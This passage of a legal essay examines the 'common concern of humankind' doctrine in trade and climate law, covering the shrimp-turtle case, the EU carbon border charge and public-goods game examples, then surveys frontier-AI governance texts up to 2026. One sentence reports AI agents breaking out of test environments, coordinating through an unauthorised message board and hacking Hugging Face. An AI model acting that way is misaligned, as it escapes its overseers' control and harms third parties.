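- Countries that applied for certification had no formal chance to answer objections, and received no written reasons if they failed.

The United States kept the law but applied it differently. It now accepted programmes comparable in effectiveness to its own, admitted individual shipments of shrimp caught with the device, and offered technical help. It also began negotiating with countries around the Indian Ocean. Malaysia argued that the United States had to conclude an agreement before it could restrict imports. In October 2001 the Appellate Body rejected this argument, because such a requirement would have given every negotiating partner a veto. It held that serious, good-faith efforts to negotiate were enough, as long as they continued.

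A state may restrict imports to protect a resource beyond its borders if it has a real connection to the resource, applies similar rules at home, negotiates seriously with everyone affected, allows for different conditions in exporting countries and gives exporters a fair procedure. The WTO Appellate Body derived these requirements by interpreting an ordinary trade agreement, without relying on common concern. Cottier later proposed similar requirements.

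### How the EU's carbon border charge works

The European Union's Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism is the main current example of a trade measure that one government has adopted for the climate. Power stations and factories in the EU must hand over an allowance for each tonne of carbon dioxide they emit. Without a charge at the border, steelmaking might move to countries where emitting is free, so the mechanism requires importers to buy certificates at about the same price as EU allowances. It covers iron and steel, aluminium, cement, fertilisers, hydrogen and electricity.

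The calculation is complicated because EU factories still receive some allowances free. The number depends on a benchmark, roughly the emissions of an efficient plant. Under the schedule the EU adopted in 2023, the free share falls from 97.5% of the benchmark in 2026 to zero in 2034. Importers owe correspondingly fewer certificates.

Suppose a foreign mill emits 2 tonnes of carbon dioxide per tonne of steel, the benchmark is 1.4 tonnes and the carbon price stays at €80. These three figures are invented, but the percentages in the table are the EU's.

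| Year | Free share of the benchmark | Emissions exempt | Emissions to pay for | Charge on 1 tonne of steel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 97.5% | 1.365 tonnes | 0.635 tonnes | €50.80 |
| 2030 | 51.5% | 0.721 tonnes | 1.279 tonnes | €102.32 |
| 2034 | 0% | None | 2 tonnes | €160 |

An EU mill with the same emissions would pay the same amounts for its allowances, which is the EU's main answer to accusations of discrimination. A foreign mill that emitted only 0.5 tonnes would face a charge of €40 in 2034.

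The importer can also deduct any carbon price the producer has paid at home. If the exporting country charged €10 for each tonne of carbon dioxide, the mill would pay its own government €20, and the importer would owe €140 in 2034 instead of €160. If that country raised its price to €80, its government would collect the whole €160 and the EU would collect nothing. This gives other governments a strong reason to price carbon themselves, so the charge can influence policy abroad as well as protect European industry.

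Importers have been incurring the charge on goods since January 2026, although they can buy the first certificates only from February 2027.

### What India, China and Russia object to

According to *Securing compatibility of carbon border adjustments*, Brazil, China, India, South Africa and Russia argue that carbon border charges violate WTO law and the principle of differentiated responsibilities.

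The argument about differentiated responsibilities is stronger. The EU charges for the emissions in a tonne of steel wherever it comes from, so a mill in India pays the same rate as a mill in a rich country, although India has emitted far less per person than Europe. The EU can reply that India is still free to choose its own national target, but an Indian steelmaker that depends on European customers has much less choice. Unless India prices carbon itself, the money from the charge also goes to Europe.

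De Stefano (2026) finds the mechanism compatible with WTO law overall but thinks it does too little for differentiated responsibilities, and he recommends special treatment for the least developed countries. Leturcq (2022), in *The European Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism*, applies Cottier's doctrine directly and concludes that the EU should redistribute the direct revenue and open cooperation on cleaner industry to other countries. Ahmad and Bogdanova also want such measures to spare low- and middle-income countries unreasonable costs. These supporters of the doctrine all favor using the charge in some form, but they agree with part of the developing countries' criticism.

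Redistributing the revenue would answer the objection better than exempting countries. A full exemption for a large steel producer would encourage mills to move there, which the EU wants to prevent. Returning the money to the exporting country would reduce its losses and preserve the incentive to cut emissions.

Russia's complaint is more about competition. Vesti, a Russian state news outlet, quotes the economy ministry calling the mechanism a discriminatory tool for keeping out competitive imports. The ministry also accused the EU of abusing the "green agenda" to give its own producers an artificial advantage.

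### Where the WTO case and the climate talks stand

Russia opened the first WTO case against the mechanism in May 2025 by requesting consultations. In July 2026 it asked for a panel, a small group of experts who decide a dispute. According to dpa-AFX's *WTO prüft Russlands Vorwürfe gegen EU-Handelsregeln* (2026), the EU blocked the first request, but a second request leads to a panel automatically, and the WTO set one up on 25 September. The panel will also examine alleged export subsidies in the EU's emissions trading system.

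EU representatives said they were confident that both schemes complied with WTO rules. They also found it remarkable that a country waging a war of aggression should rely on international law to get access to the European market. That reaction is understandable, but the legal question would be the same if India had brought the case.

Thailand and 17 other WTO members have reserved the right to take part as third parties, according to bangkokbiznews' *‘รัสเซีย’เปิดศึกกติกาคาร์บอน‘ยุโรป ’ WTOสั่งสอบ‘CBAM–ระบบ ETS’* (2026). They can make submissions without joining either side. They have an interest in the ruling because it will affect anyone who sells steel or aluminium to Europe.

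The panel's ruling is unlikely to settle the dispute. The Appellate Body has had too few members to hear appeals since December 2019 because the United States has blocked appointments. A losing party can therefore keep the panel's report from becoming binding by appealing it.

In the climate talks, China, India and other developing countries have pressed since 2023 for a formal agenda item on unilateral trade measures, but the EU and others resisted. At the Belém conference in November 2025, the parties compromised by agreeing to hold dialogues on trade in June of 2026, 2027 and 2028, and a high-level event in 2028 to exchange views. The parties can discuss the carbon charge at these dialogues, but the dialogues have no power to approve or reject it.

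### Article 3(5) and Principle 12

Opponents of unilateral measures can rely on two texts from 1992, and both address trade much more directly than any recital about common concern.

Article 3(5) of the climate convention provides that climate measures, "including unilateral ones", should not be a means of arbitrary or unjustifiable discrimination or a disguised restriction on trade. The negotiators took this language almost word for word from the opening paragraph of GATT Article XX. Developing countries cite the provision as a warning to the EU, but it also implies that some unilateral climate measures are acceptable, since otherwise there would be no need to say how states should design them.

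Under Principle 12 of the Rio Declaration, which is stricter, states should avoid unilateral action on environmental problems outside the importing country's jurisdiction, and measures against global problems should "as far as possible" rest on international consensus. The background was another American ban, on tuna caught in ways that killed dolphins. Mexico challenged it, and in 1991 a GATT panel found against the United States, partly because it thought the exceptions did not let one country impose its conservation policy on others.

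Neither text forbids the EU's charge. Article 3(5) uses "should", and the Rio Declaration is not a treaty. In the shrimp case, the Appellate Body cited Principle 12 as a reason to negotiate first but did not treat it as a ban on acting alone. The EU can also argue that Principle 12 barely applies to climate change, because emissions from a foreign steel mill affect Europe's own climate.

Even so, these texts make it difficult to read a right to act alone into the phrase "common concern". The governments that called climate change a common concern in the convention's preamble included a caution about unilateral measures in its articles, and did not authorise or require anyone to act against free riders. The convention therefore supports the objections to Cottier's third duty more than it supports the duty itself.

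### What the phrase adds to the trade exceptions

The EU can defend its charge without mentioning common concern. WTO law has an exception for measures relating to the conservation of exhaustible natural resources. A WTO panel accepted in 1996 that clean air is such a resource, and a stable climate seems at least as easy to fit into that category. Another exception covers measures necessary to protect human, animal or plant life or health.

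The phrase "common concern" would help most where the state restricting trade has only a weak connection to the harm. The Appellate Body was able to point to turtles swimming through American waters. A country that banned timber from a foreign forest to protect a rare frog found only there would have a much weaker link. It could cite the biodiversity convention's recital that conservation is a common concern of humankind as evidence of a legitimate interest. The exporting country would reply by citing the next recital, on states' sovereign rights.

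Common concern status could also help show how important a measure's goal is. When WTO judges decide whether a measure is "necessary", they weigh the importance of its goal against its effect on trade. A declaration by nearly all states that a problem concerns everyone is good evidence of importance, although few judges would need convincing that climate change is important.

The phrase cannot help a state answer a claim of discrimination, the issue on which the United States lost in 1998 and on which the EU is probably most exposed. A panel will have to decide whether the EU calculates foreign emissions fairly, whether it gives proper credit for climate policies other than carbon prices, and whether rich and poor countries count as having "the same conditions". A shared concern about the climate doesn't settle any of these questions. Saigal (2022) observes that the European Commission's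 assurances of legality did little to reduce resentment of the charge abroad, and calling the charge a response to a common concern would probably do no better.

### Sanctions for grave human rights abuses

Bogdanova extends the doctrine to human rights, where governments often impose economic sanctions unilaterally. No human rights treaty describes its subject as a common concern of humankind, so the extension is entirely a proposal.

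She limits it with three conditions. The abuses must be grave, meaning they attack the essential core of a right. They must be systematic, forming a persistent pattern. They must also potentially threaten international peace and security, for example by driving large numbers of refugees across borders. Violations of the most fundamental rules, which lawyers call *jus cogens* and which no treaty can override, would always qualify.

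The condition about peace and security gives the proposal some support in practice. In 1991 the UN Security Council found that Iraq's repression of civilians threatened the region's peace, because it had driven people, many of them Kurds, towards and across the borders. But the Council has been inconsistent. China and Russia blocked resolutions on Myanmar in 2007 and on Syria from 2011, although refugees were leaving both countries. Where governments disagree, a state acting alone would therefore often have to decide for itself whether the condition was met.

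The duties would apply in the same order as for climate change. A government that abuses its people because its institutions are weak or poor should ask for help, and others should provide it. A government that abuses them deliberately should let others investigate. If it refuses to cooperate and the abuses continue, other states would have first the right and then the duty to impose sanctions. This duty would apply to every state, including those that trade heavily with the offender, which is one reason governments are unlikely to accept it soon.

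Existing trade law allows only some of these sanctions. The GATT has an exception for measures necessary to protect "public morals", and in 2014 the Appellate Body accepted that European concern about cruel seal hunting fell within it. A government could similarly argue that its citizens object to buying goods made with forced labour. The argument is weaker for a general embargo, because most of the goods it stops have nothing to do with the abuse.

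There is also an exception for security measures in an "emergency in international relations". In a 2019 case about Russian restrictions on Ukrainian goods in transit, a panel took that phrase to mean situations such as armed conflict or serious crisis. A state can hardly claim that abuses on another continent endanger its own security. Bogdanova concludes that the two exceptions cover only a tiny fraction of human rights sanctions.

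Her solution is to let common concern influence how judges read both exceptions, so that grave and systematic abuses could themselves count as an emergency. This would be a large change. The security exception already leaves governments to decide mostly for themselves what their security requires, and governments with worse motives could also use a wider definition of emergency. Ahmad and Bogdanova worry about this freedom in the case of climate sanctions and want the doctrine to restrict it. The two positions are compatible only if the doctrine's conditions apply whenever a state uses the wider exception, and no WTO rule currently requires that.

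### Countermeasures by states not themselves injured

Many sanctions break no rule, such as stopping aid that a government had no duty to give, which is unfriendly but lawful. A countermeasure is an act that would normally be unlawful, such as freezing assets that a treaty protects. International law allows an injured state to take countermeasures to make the wrongdoer comply, but it is disputed whether states that were not injured may do so too.

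The International Law Commission's 2001 articles on state responsibility preserve the right of uninjured states to take "lawful measures", but leave open whether these include countermeasures. The Commission thought there was too little state practice to support a rule. Bogdanova reports that later scholars have found abundant practice, but she still considers the matter far from settled. She notes that Russia and China, which strongly oppose unilateral sanctions, also use them.

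In a prominent later example, the EU, the United States and others froze the Russian central bank's reserves in 2022 after Russia invaded Ukraine. Russia had not attacked any of them. If the freeze broke the rules on state immunity, they would need something like a right to third-party countermeasures to justify it. But governments often impose sanctions without explaining their legal basis, which weakens the practice as evidence of customary law.

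The 2025 climate opinion confirmed that uninjured states may demand that a polluter comply, but did not establish that they may use countermeasures to force it to. Cottier's doctrine would allow such countermeasures for common concerns. It might not be enough to justify trade measures, because WTO members have agreed to settle their trade disputes through WTO procedures. Ahmad and Bogdanova accept that these rules displace the general law on countermeasures, so a trade embargo could be lawful under customary law and still violate the GATT.

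### Is this a tool for large economies only?

Every state formally has the right to restrict trade over a common concern, but this right mostly helps the few states with large markets. The EU can change how foreign mills make steel because so many of them want to sell there, while an island threatened by rising seas could ban a large emitter's steel with almost no effect on the emitter. States with large markets are also the most likely to describe their own industrial interests as a common concern.

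Cottier anticipated much of this in 2012. He expected opposition and perhaps retaliation when large powers acted, and had "little doubt" that common concern would encourage protectionism. But he thought trade judges had experience separating genuine policies from protectionist ones and could do it here too. He also hoped that resistance would push governments to negotiate common rules.

His later safeguards are more specific. As Ahmad and Bogdanova describe them, a state may act only when necessary, and it must inform others beforehand, act openly and proportionately, and accept judicial review. Proportionality would also rule out measures with little chance of working. These conditions are sensible, and the shrimp case is evidence that judges can apply similar ones and make a powerful country change its behaviour. They are much less reassuring when the Appellate Body cannot hear appeals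 or a government relies on the security exception, because prior notice and good intentions are then largely left to the government imposing the measure.

Cottier's best example of a unilateral measure leading to negotiations is the EU's decision to make airlines hold emissions allowances for all flights to and from Europe from 2012. He credits it with getting governments to negotiate at the International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN body for air transport, which agreed a global scheme in 2016. But China, India, Russia and the United States had all opposed the EU measure, and the EU suspended it for intercontinental flights before airlines had to pay. Pressure from one large market did produce an agreement, but other large economies had enough power to make it weaker than the EU measure, and it required airlines to offset only the growth in their emissions.

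The best argument of the doctrine's supporters is probably that large economies will use trade measures whether or not lawyers approve, so it is better to have conditions that others can hold them to. This is persuasive if the conditions are binding and the right to act alone is no wider than it is now. If states adopted a wider right first and left the conditions for later, weaker countries would be worse off.

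The doctrine is also a poor means of enforcing duties against rich states. Developing countries have long complained that industrialised ones transfer too little clean technology, although the climate convention requires them to promote such transfers. Ahmad and Bogdanova concede that sanctions would be hard to use here, because the economies large enough to impose them are also the main sources of the technology.

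## Global commons and global public goods as other descriptions of the climate

Cottier's case for trade measures starts from an economic problem. A state that cuts its emissions pays the whole cost but shares the benefit with every other state. Economists call such a benefit a "global public good". Lawyers and diplomats also describe the atmosphere as part of the "global commons". These two terms and common concern each describe a different feature of the climate, though people often use them interchangeably.

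### What the global commons leave out

The global commons are areas and resources beyond the territory of any state, such as the high seas and outer space. The term describes where something is without specifying which rules apply there. Fishing on the high seas, for example, is subject to very different rules from mining the deep seabed underneath.

The atmosphere fits the description of a global commons less well than the high seas do, because each state has sovereignty over the airspace above its territory. The International Law Commission addressed this in 2021 by distinguishing airspace, a fixed zone, from the atmosphere, an envelope of gases that move across borders. The International Court of Justice included the atmosphere among the global environmental commons in its 2025 opinion.

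But the climate depends on more than the air. Power stations emit carbon dioxide and forests absorb it, and both are usually within a state's territory. The term "global commons" therefore fits the atmosphere, where emissions end up, but not the places they come from. "Common concern" covers both because it applies to the problem of climate change rather than to a place.

Economists use a narrower term, "common pool resource", for something that is hard to stop people from using and that each user partly depletes, such as a stock of fish. Barkin and Rashchupkina (2017), in *Public Goods, Common Pool Resources, and International Law*, complain that writers call almost anything that needs international cooperation a public good. They argue that many of these things are instead common pool resources and need different legal arrangements.

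The climate involves both a global commons and a global public good. The atmosphere's capacity to absorb greenhouse gases is a common pool resource, because every tonne one country emits leaves less room for the others. *Global Public Goods* (Kaul 2013) similarly describes the atmosphere as open to everyone but capable of being overused. A stable climate is closer to a pure public good, because a Kenyan farmer who benefits from predictable rain does not reduce the benefit to a farmer in France.

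Overuse of a commons requires limits and a way to divide them up, as in emissions trading, whereas an under-supplied public good requires contributions. A state that burns less coal both limits its use and contributes, but a state that removes carbon dioxide from the air is mainly contributing.

### Why states under-supply a stable climate

Nobody can be excluded from a public good, so people can enjoy it without paying. Within a country, the government can tax everyone and provide the good. Inge Kaul, a former official of the UN Development Programme, points out that there is no international equivalent of the state, so cooperation has to be worthwhile for each government.

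In a simple example, ten states each decide whether to take one climate action. An action costs the state that takes it 10 and gives each of the ten states a benefit of 3.

| Number of states that act | Net gain of each state that acts | Net gain of each state that does not |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | −7 | 3 |
| 4 | 2 | 12 |
| 9 | 17 | 27 |
| 10 | 20 | – |

Each action produces total benefits of 30 for a cost of 10, so all ten states are better off if they all act. But each state is always 7 better off if it doesn't act, because it saves 10 and loses only 3. If nine states act, the tenth gains 27 by doing nothing and 20 by joining them. If every government reasons this way, no state acts and none of them gains anything.

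A treaty helps only somewhat if states can leave it freely. Suppose members keep acting only while they are better off than with no treaty. Four members would each gain 2. If one left, the other three would lose 1 each by continuing, so they would stop, and the state that left would end up with 0. All four therefore have a reason to stay. With five members, each would gain 5, but one could leave and gain 12, because the other four would still gain by continuing. The stable treaty has four members and produces a total gain of 80, compared with 200 if all ten states act.

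A penalty of more than 7 for staying out would change the result, which is the economic case for Cottier's trade measures. However, a state that imposes a penalty usually loses something too, and every state that acts benefits from the penalty, so governments may leave it to others to impose one.

Real states differ more than these ten. Cottier and colleagues note that some countries at high latitudes may even benefit from climate change, and that nobody can estimate very precisely the costs and benefits of acting. Suppose one of the ten states gets only 0.5 from each action. If all ten act, it pays 10 and receives 5, which leaves it worse off than if nobody had acted. It would refuse for that reason, though its refusal would look like free riding. If the other nine paid its costs, it would gain 5 by acting and 4.5 by staying out, so it would have a small reason to join. The others would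 pay about 1.1 each for an action worth 3 to each of them.

Kaul (2016), in *Putting Climate Finance into Context*, thinks economists may have overstated the risk of free riding for roughly this reason. Governments answer to many groups at home, so their motives are mixed, and they sometimes reject an agreement because they find it unattractive. She suggests viewing climate cooperation partly as an exchange, in which one group of countries pays for another's reforms and both sides need to consider the price fair. She also favours policies with quick local benefits. In the example, a state whose action also brought it cleaner air worth 8 would gain 1 even by acting alone.

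Kaul blames some of the under-supply on how governments budget. In 2013–14, donor countries committed an average of $25 billion a year in climate-related bilateral aid, or 18% of all their bilateral aid, up from 4% a decade earlier. She objects that climate spending benefits everyone, including the donors, whereas aid is meant to help particular countries develop. Paying for climate action from aid budgets also makes it hard to check whether climate money is "new and additional", as the climate convention requires. She wants donors to put the two in separate budget lines.

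### Why under-supply implies no legal duty

The ten-state example predicts what governments will do if they care only about their own gains, but it doesn't show that the state with 27 has acted unlawfully. Showing that would require a rule obliging the state to act, such as a treaty commitment or the customary duty to prevent significant harm.

The economic definition is also too broad to create duties. Kaul stresses that "good" in this sense does not imply approval, so even a disease or a crime can count if it potentially affects everyone. Scientific knowledge is a public good too, but no general rule requires every state to pay for research whenever others would benefit. The example of the ten states also works the same way whether they are rich or poor and whether or not they caused the problem, while differentiated responsibilities depend on those facts.

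### Three types of supply

Daniel Bodansky doubts that the idea of global public goods is as new to lawyers as the term. In the abstract of *What's in a Concept* (2012), he calls these goods "externalities writ large", meaning side effects on others at a global scale. He still finds the economic literature useful because it distinguishes types of public goods by how states produce them, which may depend on the sum of everyone's efforts, on the weakest link or on a single best effort.

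In the ten-state example, an action still costs 10. If the good depends on the sum of efforts, each action gives every state 3, as before. Every state gets 30 once all ten act if the good depends on the weakest link, or as soon as one acts if it depends on the single best effort.

| Type | Example | If no other state acts | If all nine others act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of efforts | Cutting greenhouse gas emissions | Act: −7. Stay out: 0 | Act: 20. Stay out: 27 |
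| Weakest link | Eradicating polio | Act: −10. Stay out: 0 | Act: 20. Stay out: 0 |
| Single best effort | Deflecting an asteroid | Act: 20. Stay out: 0 | Act: 20. Stay out: 30 |

When the result depends on the sum of efforts, states are always tempted to leave the work to others. They need to agree on how much each will do, check that each does it, and find a way to reward those that act or penalise those that don't. This is the hardest of the three types to organise, and it includes most climate policy.

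*Why Cooperate* (Barrett, 2007) uses polio and asteroids, among other examples, to show that global public goods involve different incentives. Polio can spread again from any country where the virus still circulates. No state gains by being the one that fails to eliminate it, so free riding is a minor problem. But a government may lack the money or doctors to do its part, or may doubt that others will do theirs. The most useful cooperation is therefore to help the weakest country and assure every country that the others will follow through.

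If an asteroid threatened Earth, one capable state would be willing to act even if nobody helped. Each state would prefer somebody else to pay, but they would mainly need to agree on who acts, how to share the cost and who makes the decision.

The three types also raise different questions of legitimacy, the other subject of Bodansky's article. A state can deflect an asteroid without changing other countries' laws, but it can't cut their emissions without influencing what happens inside their borders. The international lawyer Nico Krisch used the types to consider when states might justifiably act without others' consent, and the commentary *From Contract to Status* calls this a useful framework. By this reasoning, emission cuts are a poor candidate for such action because they need many governments to keep cooperating.

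The climate doesn't fit entirely into one type of public good. A cheap way to store electricity, for example, might need only one successful inventor. Weitzman (2012), in *A Voting Architecture for the Governance of Free-Driver Externalities*, argues that putting reflective particles into the stratosphere to block sunlight might be so cheap that one state could do it alone. He calls this a "free driver" problem, in contrast to the free rider problem of cutting emissions, because one government might cool the planet more than others want. States would need a rule for how much is allowed, and Weitzman proposes a form of voting.

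### What common concern adds and lacks

Common concern adds a claim about shared responsibility. An economist can explain why a free rider behaves as it does, and may even recommend that others pay it to stop, but a declaration of common concern gives those others a reason to call its behaviour wrong.

The phrase "common concern of humankind" does not account for incentives. Declaring a problem a common concern changes none of the numbers in the tables unless governments value their reputation at more than 7. The phrase also treats all shared problems alike, whereas the types of supply help to identify which states must take part and whether they mainly need money, reassurance or penalties.

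The ideas of global public goods and common concern could support each other, but scholars have mostly developed them separately. Cottier and colleagues found in 2014 that the debate on global public goods did not focus on common concern. Their proposal combines the two by using common concern to justify penalties that would change states' incentives.

Global public goods have some of the same problems of definition as common concern. KEI's collection of definitions, *Global Public Goods, transnational public goods*, includes a World Bank list that covers trade and the international financial system as well as the environment and communicable diseases. Long and Woolley argue that the concept is rhetorically effective but poorly defined. This is a reasonable complaint about long lists, but the economic definition provides a clearer test than common concern has. Under that definition, a good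 is public if nobody can be excluded from it and one person's use does not leave less for others.

### Portugal and the campaign to return to heritage

Common Home of Humanity, the group that wants a stable climate recognised as common heritage, thinks responsibility and incentives both depend on first giving the climate a legal status. It has persuaded one national parliament, Portugal's, to adopt its goal. In February 2021 the country's environmental advisory council recommended that a future climate law recognise a stable climate as common heritage. More than 260 Portuguese academics signed a petition, and a separate public petition collected thousands of signatures. Parliament approved the law on 5 November 2021.

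Portugal's *Climate Framework Law* (Assembly of the Republic, 2021) acknowledges a climate emergency. Under Article 15(f), Portuguese diplomacy must aim to have the United Nations recognise a stable climate as a common heritage of humankind. In *Clima Património da Humanidade*, Paulo Magalhães (2024) credits Portugal as the first country to recognise that the planet is more than a territory. Magalhães, a legal researcher at the University of Porto, is not a neutral judge, since he also wrote the campaign's main document.

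Common Home of Humanity's *Why we need to Recognize a Stable Climate as a Common Heritage* starts from how international law divides the world. States own territory, and the commons are whatever is left over. A stable climate fits neither category, because it is a pattern in how air, water and energy move around the planet. The group compares territory to hardware and this pattern to software.

The group argues that a stable climate still belongs to nobody because the United Nations chose in 1988 to address the problem of climate change instead. If a country restores a forest or removes carbon dioxide from the air, the benefit spreads around the world and disappears into what the group calls a "global legal void", where no owner exists who could pay for it. The document gives the example of a whale whose services to nature economists value at about €2 million. Because the whale swims through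 many countries' waters, it is unclear who should receive the money for keeping it alive.

The proposed solution has three steps, based on the economist Elinor Ostrom's work on how communities manage shared resources:

- Define the resource, using scientific limits for nine planetary processes, such as climate change and ocean acidification. The benchmark is the relatively stable state of the planet over the past 11,700 years.
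- Make all of humankind, including future generations, its owner.
- Match the rules for using the resource with rules for maintaining it, so that those who restore the climate receive compensation.

The group answers the objection that nobody can own something intangible by pointing to copyright, which has existed since the early eighteenth century, and to the legal recognition of radio frequencies and satellite orbits.

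### How convincing is the case for heritage?

The campaign identifies a real weakness in common concern. The concept focuses on harm, and it doesn't entitle a country that removes more carbon than it emits to demand payment just because everyone benefits. Removing carbon dioxide is a public good that states will probably under-supply.

Governments can pay to remove carbon dioxide from the atmosphere without deciding who owns the climate. The Paris Agreement encourages payments to countries that protect forests and increase the carbon stored in them, and governments can subsidise machines that capture carbon dioxide. These payments are too small, more for lack of funding than because of the climate's legal status.

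Heritage status would not by itself solve the incentive problem either. Suppose the ten states set up a climate fund in humankind's name. Each member pays in 8 and gets it back only if it acts. A member now gains 1 by acting, whatever the others do, so all the members act. But if the other nine act, a state gains 27 by staying outside the fund, compared with 20 by joining, so states would free ride by not joining instead of by not cutting emissions. To prevent this, the fund would need the power to collect money from states that don't want to pay, and in 1989 governments were already wary of a new authority for the atmosphere.

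The claim that a good must have an owner before the law can protect it is also doubtful. States have successfully protected the ozone layer through the Montreal Protocol without making it anyone's property. Common Home of Humanity argues that the rule against causing environmental harm leaves out the global commons, but the version it quotes, from the 1972 Stockholm Declaration, expressly covers areas beyond national jurisdiction. In a 2025 opinion, the International Court of Justice applied the duty to prevent harm to the climate system as a whole, again without naming an owner. The opinion came after the campaign's document and considerably weakens the campaign's argument that the law can't deal with the climate as a single system.

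The document also uses the International Law Commission's work selectively. It quotes the Commission's earlier reasons for rejecting the phrase "common concern" and relies on the 2021 text to distinguish the atmosphere from airspace, but omits that the same text restored the phrase. That distinction also doesn't make humankind the owner of either the atmosphere or airspace.

Portugal's law can't settle the climate's legal status, because it commits only Portugal to seeking recognition, and other states would have to agree. Much of the law had still not been implemented in February 2026, four years after it entered into force, according to Lisboeta News' *European Parliament confirms agreement to reduce greenhouse gas emissions*. Portugal's parliament had rejected a proposal from the environmental party PAN to implement it.

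## What states and scientists have said about shared risk from frontier AI

Governments have described the risks of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, as international and possibly catastrophic. But the main intergovernmental texts on AI up to late 2026 do not call these risks a "common concern of humankind". Several use similar wording, but most of those are not legally binding.

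### The nearest official wording

The Bletchley Declaration comes closest to the wording of "common concern". The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, adopted it at a British summit in November 2023. They warned that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm" and agreed that many AI risks are "inherently international in nature". They also planned to identify "AI safety risks of shared concern".

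In the climate convention, governments used "common concern" to declare that climate change concerns everyone. In the Bletchley Declaration they used "shared concern", which means nearly the same thing in ordinary English, but they only undertook to identify which AI risks concern everyone. The Bletchley Declaration is also a political statement, so it has no binding articles that the phrase could help a court interpret.

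A few weeks earlier, China had come almost as close to calling AI a common concern. Its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 called the governance of AI "a common task faced by all countries in the world". This resembles the biodiversity convention, in which the common concern is also a task (conservation), but the initiative is one government's proposal.

The UN General Assembly has been more cautious. In March 2024, it adopted without a vote its first general resolution on AI, which the United States drafted. The resolution promotes "safe, secure and trustworthy" systems, leaves out military uses, and treats the risks largely as obstacles to sustainable development. A Chinese-led resolution that July dealt with helping developing countries build and use AI.

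The one binding treaty is the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI, adopted in May 2024. In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) quote its explanatory report, which refers to "problems confronting humankind" as a result of advances in AI, among other things. But the treaty is about human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and they find that it doesn't specifically address the possibility of human extinction.

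### The UN's panel and dialogue

In August 2025 the General Assembly set up the 40-member Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and a yearly Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel looks like an AI version of the IPCC, the UN's climate science panel, but its mandate is narrower. In 1988 the Assembly asked the IPCC to consider what a treaty might contain, and it has not asked the AI panel to do the same. The AI panel's reports are supposed to be relevant to policy without prescribing it.

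The dialogue first met in Geneva in July 2026. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, named safety, human rights, capacity and transparency as its priorities, according to *UN chief calls for safe, inclusive AI benefiting all* (2026). In September he asked governments to work towards a multilateral AI Risk Management Framework with independent oversight, according to Xinhua's *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026).

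Guterres also named runaway AI, the climate crisis and deepening inequality as "three existential threats", according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). It adds that 128 of the 194 statements in that month's general debate mentioned AI, while only five had done so four years earlier. Governments are clearly paying attention, but this isn't good evidence of a legal position, because many of those speakers wanted access to AI, and the Secretary-General cannot accept obligations on behalf of member states.

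The latest global AI summit, in New Delhi in February 2026, did not go further. The United States and China both endorsed its declaration, which dealt mostly with spreading the benefits of AI and relied on voluntary measures.

### The Security Council briefing of September 2026

On 23 September 2026 France convened the Security Council's first meeting devoted to safety risks from increasingly capable AI, including loss of human control. Shortly before the meeting, the UN's scientific panel had described how agents built by OpenAI broke out of their test environments in July, coordinated through an unauthorised message board and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

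The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the panel, told the Council it faced a threat that "none can contain alone", according to The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026). He named three dangers: catastrophic misuse, concentration of power, and loss of control over AI systems. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports that he asked for a common definition of AI incidents and a shared system for reporting them. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, suggested starting with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons.

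The five permanent members disagreed about who should make the rules. The table draws on the Center on International Cooperation's account and Xinhua's Chinese-language report of the meeting.

| State | Position at the briefing |
|---|---|
| France | States should write rules together within the UN and create a global governance mechanism |
| China | States should cooperate more closely and give equal weight to development and security |
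| United Kingdom | Governments must make sure that AI is safe and AI companies are transparent |
| United States | Rapid progress is no reason to pause, and dialogue must not drift "toward global governance" |
| Russia | Each state should decide on its own controls, and any dialogue should be intergovernmental and based on consensus |

The negotiators of 1992, who put recitals on sovereignty next to the ones on common concern, would have found Russia's position familiar. France argued that AI spreads expertise that people could use for cyber, biological or chemical attacks, which would bring it within the Council's responsibility for peace and security. Because that argument depends on misuse, it is less clear that the Council could treat an accident in a company's laboratory the same way, although a serious enough loss of control would probably qualify.

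The Council can adopt decisions that bind all UN members, but this was a briefing, and the United States could veto any binding decision.

### What the United States accepts

The United States signed the Bletchley Declaration under President Biden but refused to sign the statement of the Paris AI summit in February 2025, under President Trump. A year later, 117 states voted to appoint the UN panel's members, while the United States and Paraguay voted against.

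The Trump administration has also preferred voluntary arrangements at home. A June 2026 executive order directed federal agencies to design a framework under which developers would give the government up to 30 days of access to frontier models before release. The order rejected mandatory licensing, as GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* (2026) explains.

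The White House Accord on Super Intelligence followed on 29 September. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026), which describes the accord as a set of voluntary commitments. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. These measures could reduce risks for people everywhere. But the companies made their promises to the American government, so the accord gives foreign governments no right to see the auditors' findings.

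The United States accepts some bilateral cooperation. After President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September, both governments announced a dialogue on AI "to exchange views on risks and benefits" and a channel for communicating about incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements, which are almost identical except that the Americans wrote "SI" and the Chinese "AI". Wu (2026), in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, reports that the summit produced no major breakthroughs, though some experts thought these steps important.

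The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, wanted the United States and China to be able to warn each other promptly about serious incidents involving their own AI models. As of 17 November, neither government had said publicly who would staff the warning channel or what would happen after a warning, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

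This is at most a common concern in the sense of the 1949 tuna convention, a matter that two governments have agreed to handle together. Their agreement could still be more useful in an emergency than a declaration by 190 states, because most of the leading developers are in China and the United States. But other countries have no part in it, and the two governments have no obligation to pass a warning on to them.

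### Do governments already agree on the risks?

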